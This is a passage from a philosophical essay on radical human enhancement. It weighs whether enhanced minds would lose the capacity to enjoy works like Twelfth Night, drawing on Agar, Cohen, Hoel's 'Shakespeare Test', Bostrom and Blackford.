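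Agar applies this to literature in *Letter from Agar to Danaher on latest IEET articles* (2014). He writes that many of the experiences that matter most to us depend on human-level capacities, and that we care about Jane Austen's fiction because of what we learn from it about human beings. If we became something very different, we would lose much of our reason to read it. He doesn't consider posthumans or chimpanzees objectively inferior to us, but given his own values, he thinks it would be a mistake for him to become either.

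We treat children differently, and don't let an eight-year-old's present values settle everything. Parents stop her from getting married or joining the army, since her adult self will know better. Agar argues that this is justified because most children want to grow up and will do so. An adult who has no plans for radical enhancement has no enhanced future self whose values she needs to consider. If a posthuman tells her that her lifelong passion for Austen is worthless, she can reasonably ignore it.

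This argument is a good defence of people who want to stay as they are, but it is less clear that it shows others would be wrong to change, as Agar believes most of us would be. In the master's thesis *From Humanity to Posthumanity*, Falao (2016) objects that Agar's argument is circular, because being human doesn't oblige you to remain human. He adds that we have no clear definition of being human, since a person full of implants could still have ordinary human genes. But Agar could make his case without the word "human", by saying that he loves Austen's novels and wants to keep loving them.

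Blackford similarly thinks Agar would do better to appeal to values he shares with his readers than to values that belong to a whole species. But he also thinks that most of us value some openness to change, including change in our values. People train to become experts on classical music knowing that they will end up with different tastes. They can meet such experts first, though, while nobody has yet undergone radical enhancement, so there is nobody to ask what it is like. This is a reason to hesitate, but it will be a weaker one once some people have tried it.

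Another reply, from a review of *Truly Human Enhancement*, is that if our descendants were so brilliant that our hardest problems bored them, they would presumably find harder ones. That is probably true, but Agar could agree with it, because he is worried that they would no longer enjoy Austen, not that they would have nothing to do.

But he may be wrong that an enhanced reader would lose interest. Primatologists spend decades following the quarrels and alliances of chimpanzees and find them fascinating. An enhanced reader might enjoy *Emma* in the same way. She would still miss something, because human readers who wince at Emma's vanity often recognise it in themselves.

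### Keeping valuable things

Agar is mostly concerned with what is good for the person who changes. The philosopher G. A. Cohen gives a reason to care about the old things themselves. In *Rescuing conservatism* (2011), he defends a bias towards keeping what is valuable, even if we could replace it with something *more* valuable. A sculptor who happily ground up a fine statue to make a slightly better one would be treating the old statue as a mere container for value.

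Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Finding Oneself in the Other* distinguishes three considerations behind this bias, all of which could apply to *Twelfth Night*. The play is valuable as a particular thing, not just for the amount of comedy it provides, which skelling might exceed. It also has personal value for some people, such as a couple who met at a performance. And perhaps we should accept some things as given, possibly including the human sense of humour, instead of trying to improve everything.

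The bias has limits. Someone with a mild bias would keep an old art if the new one was 5 per cent better, but might well give it up if the new one was fifty times better. So we can't use Cohen's view to decide what to do about skelling unless we know roughly how much better it is, and we have just seen how hard that is to judge.

We may not need a special bias to explain cases like the statue. Sass (2021) points out in *Value Conservatism and its Challenge to Consequentialism* that people who want to produce the most value overall can count a thing's historical significance as part of its value. Actors have been performing *Twelfth Night* for more than four hundred years, and no new work could have that history. Sass allows that we may still have stronger reasons to preserve such things than to produce more of them.

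Philosophers also disagree about what the bias favours. In *Conservatisms about the Valuable*, Nebel distinguishes three versions and prefers one on which our reasons depend on how the object itself is affected. But later minds could invent skelling without destroying *Twelfth Night*. The text could survive in an archive for a million years, though that seems an inadequate way to preserve a comedy if nobody can laugh at it.

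Presumably we would want to keep the practice of performing and enjoying the play, not just the text. A practice can be valuable and can die out, so Cohen's bias could cover it. The bias gives less support to the claim that a posthuman born in a thousand years ought to like the play, because that person's enjoyment doesn't yet exist for us to preserve.

### The Shakespeare Test

In *How to prevent the coming inhuman future*, the neuroscientist Erik Hoel argues that people who care about the distant future should treat keeping humanity human as no less central than preventing its destruction. He proposes a "Shakespeare Test", which a future civilisation would pass if it still reflected aspects of Shakespeare's work and could still appreciate that work. Keeping the text in an archive would therefore not be enough.

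Hoel describes three futures that he thinks would fail. In one, parents choose genes for intelligence and athleticism over empathy, and their children dismiss Shakespeare as just another Neanderthal. In another, unconscious machines take over, and any praise they gave Shakespeare would mean no more than "I LOVE SHAKESPEARE!" sprayed on a wall. In a third, human minds merge into one. He prefers a future in which people remain recognisably human, though they might settle the galaxy and eliminate disease or death, and he notes that many characters in *A Midsummer Night's Dream* are immortal.

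He admits that his preferred future would also be horrible in some ways. It would still have racism, and perhaps religious wars and another holocaust. A reader commented below the essay that human short-sightedness is wiping out other species, and that we should edit it out of ourselves if we can. This is a problem for the test, because Shakespeare's plays are full of our vices. If people could remove jealousy from themselves, it would be strange to keep it just because *Othello* might make little sense to them without it.

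Hoel's main argument also seems to support caution about futures we don't understand, but not the conclusion that they would be bad. He says that as civilisations become less like ours, we become less able to judge them, until our ethics no longer applies to them at all. But if we can't judge them, we can't call them horrors either. He also takes it as an axiom that humanness has moral worth in itself, which won't persuade anyone who doesn't already agree.

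### Who would lose?

Suppose an enhancement leaves a woman who loves *Twelfth Night* unable to enjoy it. She has lost something by her earlier standards, even if she never misses it, but the world has lost very little because millions of other people can still enjoy the play.

Tastes can also change across generations without changing in any one person. Suppose nobody ever stops liking a play, but each generation enjoys only 90 per cent of the old comedies its parents enjoyed, and adds new ones of its own. After fifty generations, people would enjoy only about half of one per cent of the comedies that the first generation did. If this is a loss, it is a loss to the world, since no person gave anything up. Agar's argument doesn't apply here, and he accepts that children born into a posthuman society wouldn't face the losses he warns about.

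Whether the world would be worse depends on what we think is valuable. An objective-list theorist who counts enjoying beautiful things as a good can usually accept new beautiful things in place of old ones. Followers of Cohen would still regret the change, much as classicists regret that most ancient Greek comedies are lost, even though we have more good comedies than anyone could watch.

### Can we keep the old pleasures as well?

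We may not have to choose between *Twelfth Night* and skelling. People could enhance themselves slowly, as Blackford recommends, and stop at each stage to assess the changes. This would help with Mill's test, because someone who had changed only a little might still be able to enjoy both the old pleasures and the new.

But a hundred steps that each seemed fine could lead to a result the person would have refused at the start. Agar makes this point with dementia, which is undesirable even if it comes on gradually. At each stage, people should therefore compare themselves with where they began, not only with the previous stage. Going slowly also means some people will die before the benefits arrive. Bostrom notes that about 150,000 people die every day without having had access to these technologies. Still, we could move quickly on treatments that keep people alive and go slowly with those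 that alter their tastes.

Enhancement could also add new capacities without removing old ones, which Bostrom thinks makes it easier to remain the same person. Someone who learns Japanese can still enjoy English puns, and someone who could enjoy both skelling and Shakespeare would be, by Mill's standard, an excellent judge of which is better.

However, some capacities can't coexist. Bostrom points out that we can't be able both to break any habit easily and to form habits that are hard to break. Similarly, once you can read, you can't look at a page in your own language and see only shapes. A person can also keep a capacity without using it. The enhanced person might choose skelling every evening and never get round to *Twelfth Night*, so she might have to set aside time for it, as Darwin wished he had done for poetry.

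If the problem is that she foresees every joke, she could choose not to, much as crossword solvers choose not to look up the answers. This would be harder for her, because she would have to ignore answers she had already worked out. If mirth requires a real commitment to a false belief, as the error theory in *Inside Jokes* holds, pretending not to know the punchline won't be enough. She would have to switch off some of her powers of prediction temporarily. This would give her back the surprise, but it wouldn't make her care about Viola and Orsino if she had stopped caring about human love affairs.

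Finally, some people could remain unenhanced. In 1929 the scientist J. D. Bernal predicted a "splitting of the human", with one part of humanity developing a balanced human life and the other going beyond it. A few million unenhanced people could go on enjoying *Twelfth Night*, while anyone who wanted to change could still do so.

People who stay unenhanced might be much worse off. Vaccari quotes an example in which fifty people out of a hundred enhance themselves and so win a larger share of the jobs and money. The other fifty then have to enhance too or fall behind. Agar also worries that radically enhanced people would have a higher moral status than ours, and might sacrifice us for their important goals, as we sacrifice animals in medical experiments. The reviewer of his book replies that they might instead have better moral judgement, and treat us better than we treat animals.

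Even kind treatment could be stifling. In another of Conitzer's stories, humans spread through the galaxy to protect the ants on Earth, but treat the Ant Hill as sacred and never alter it. The ants might have liked to live on other planets, even in slightly different hills. An unenhanced community should therefore at least let its members leave, especially its children, who never chose to be born there. But if most of the young people left, as they have left many small islands, there might soon be nobody to put on the play.
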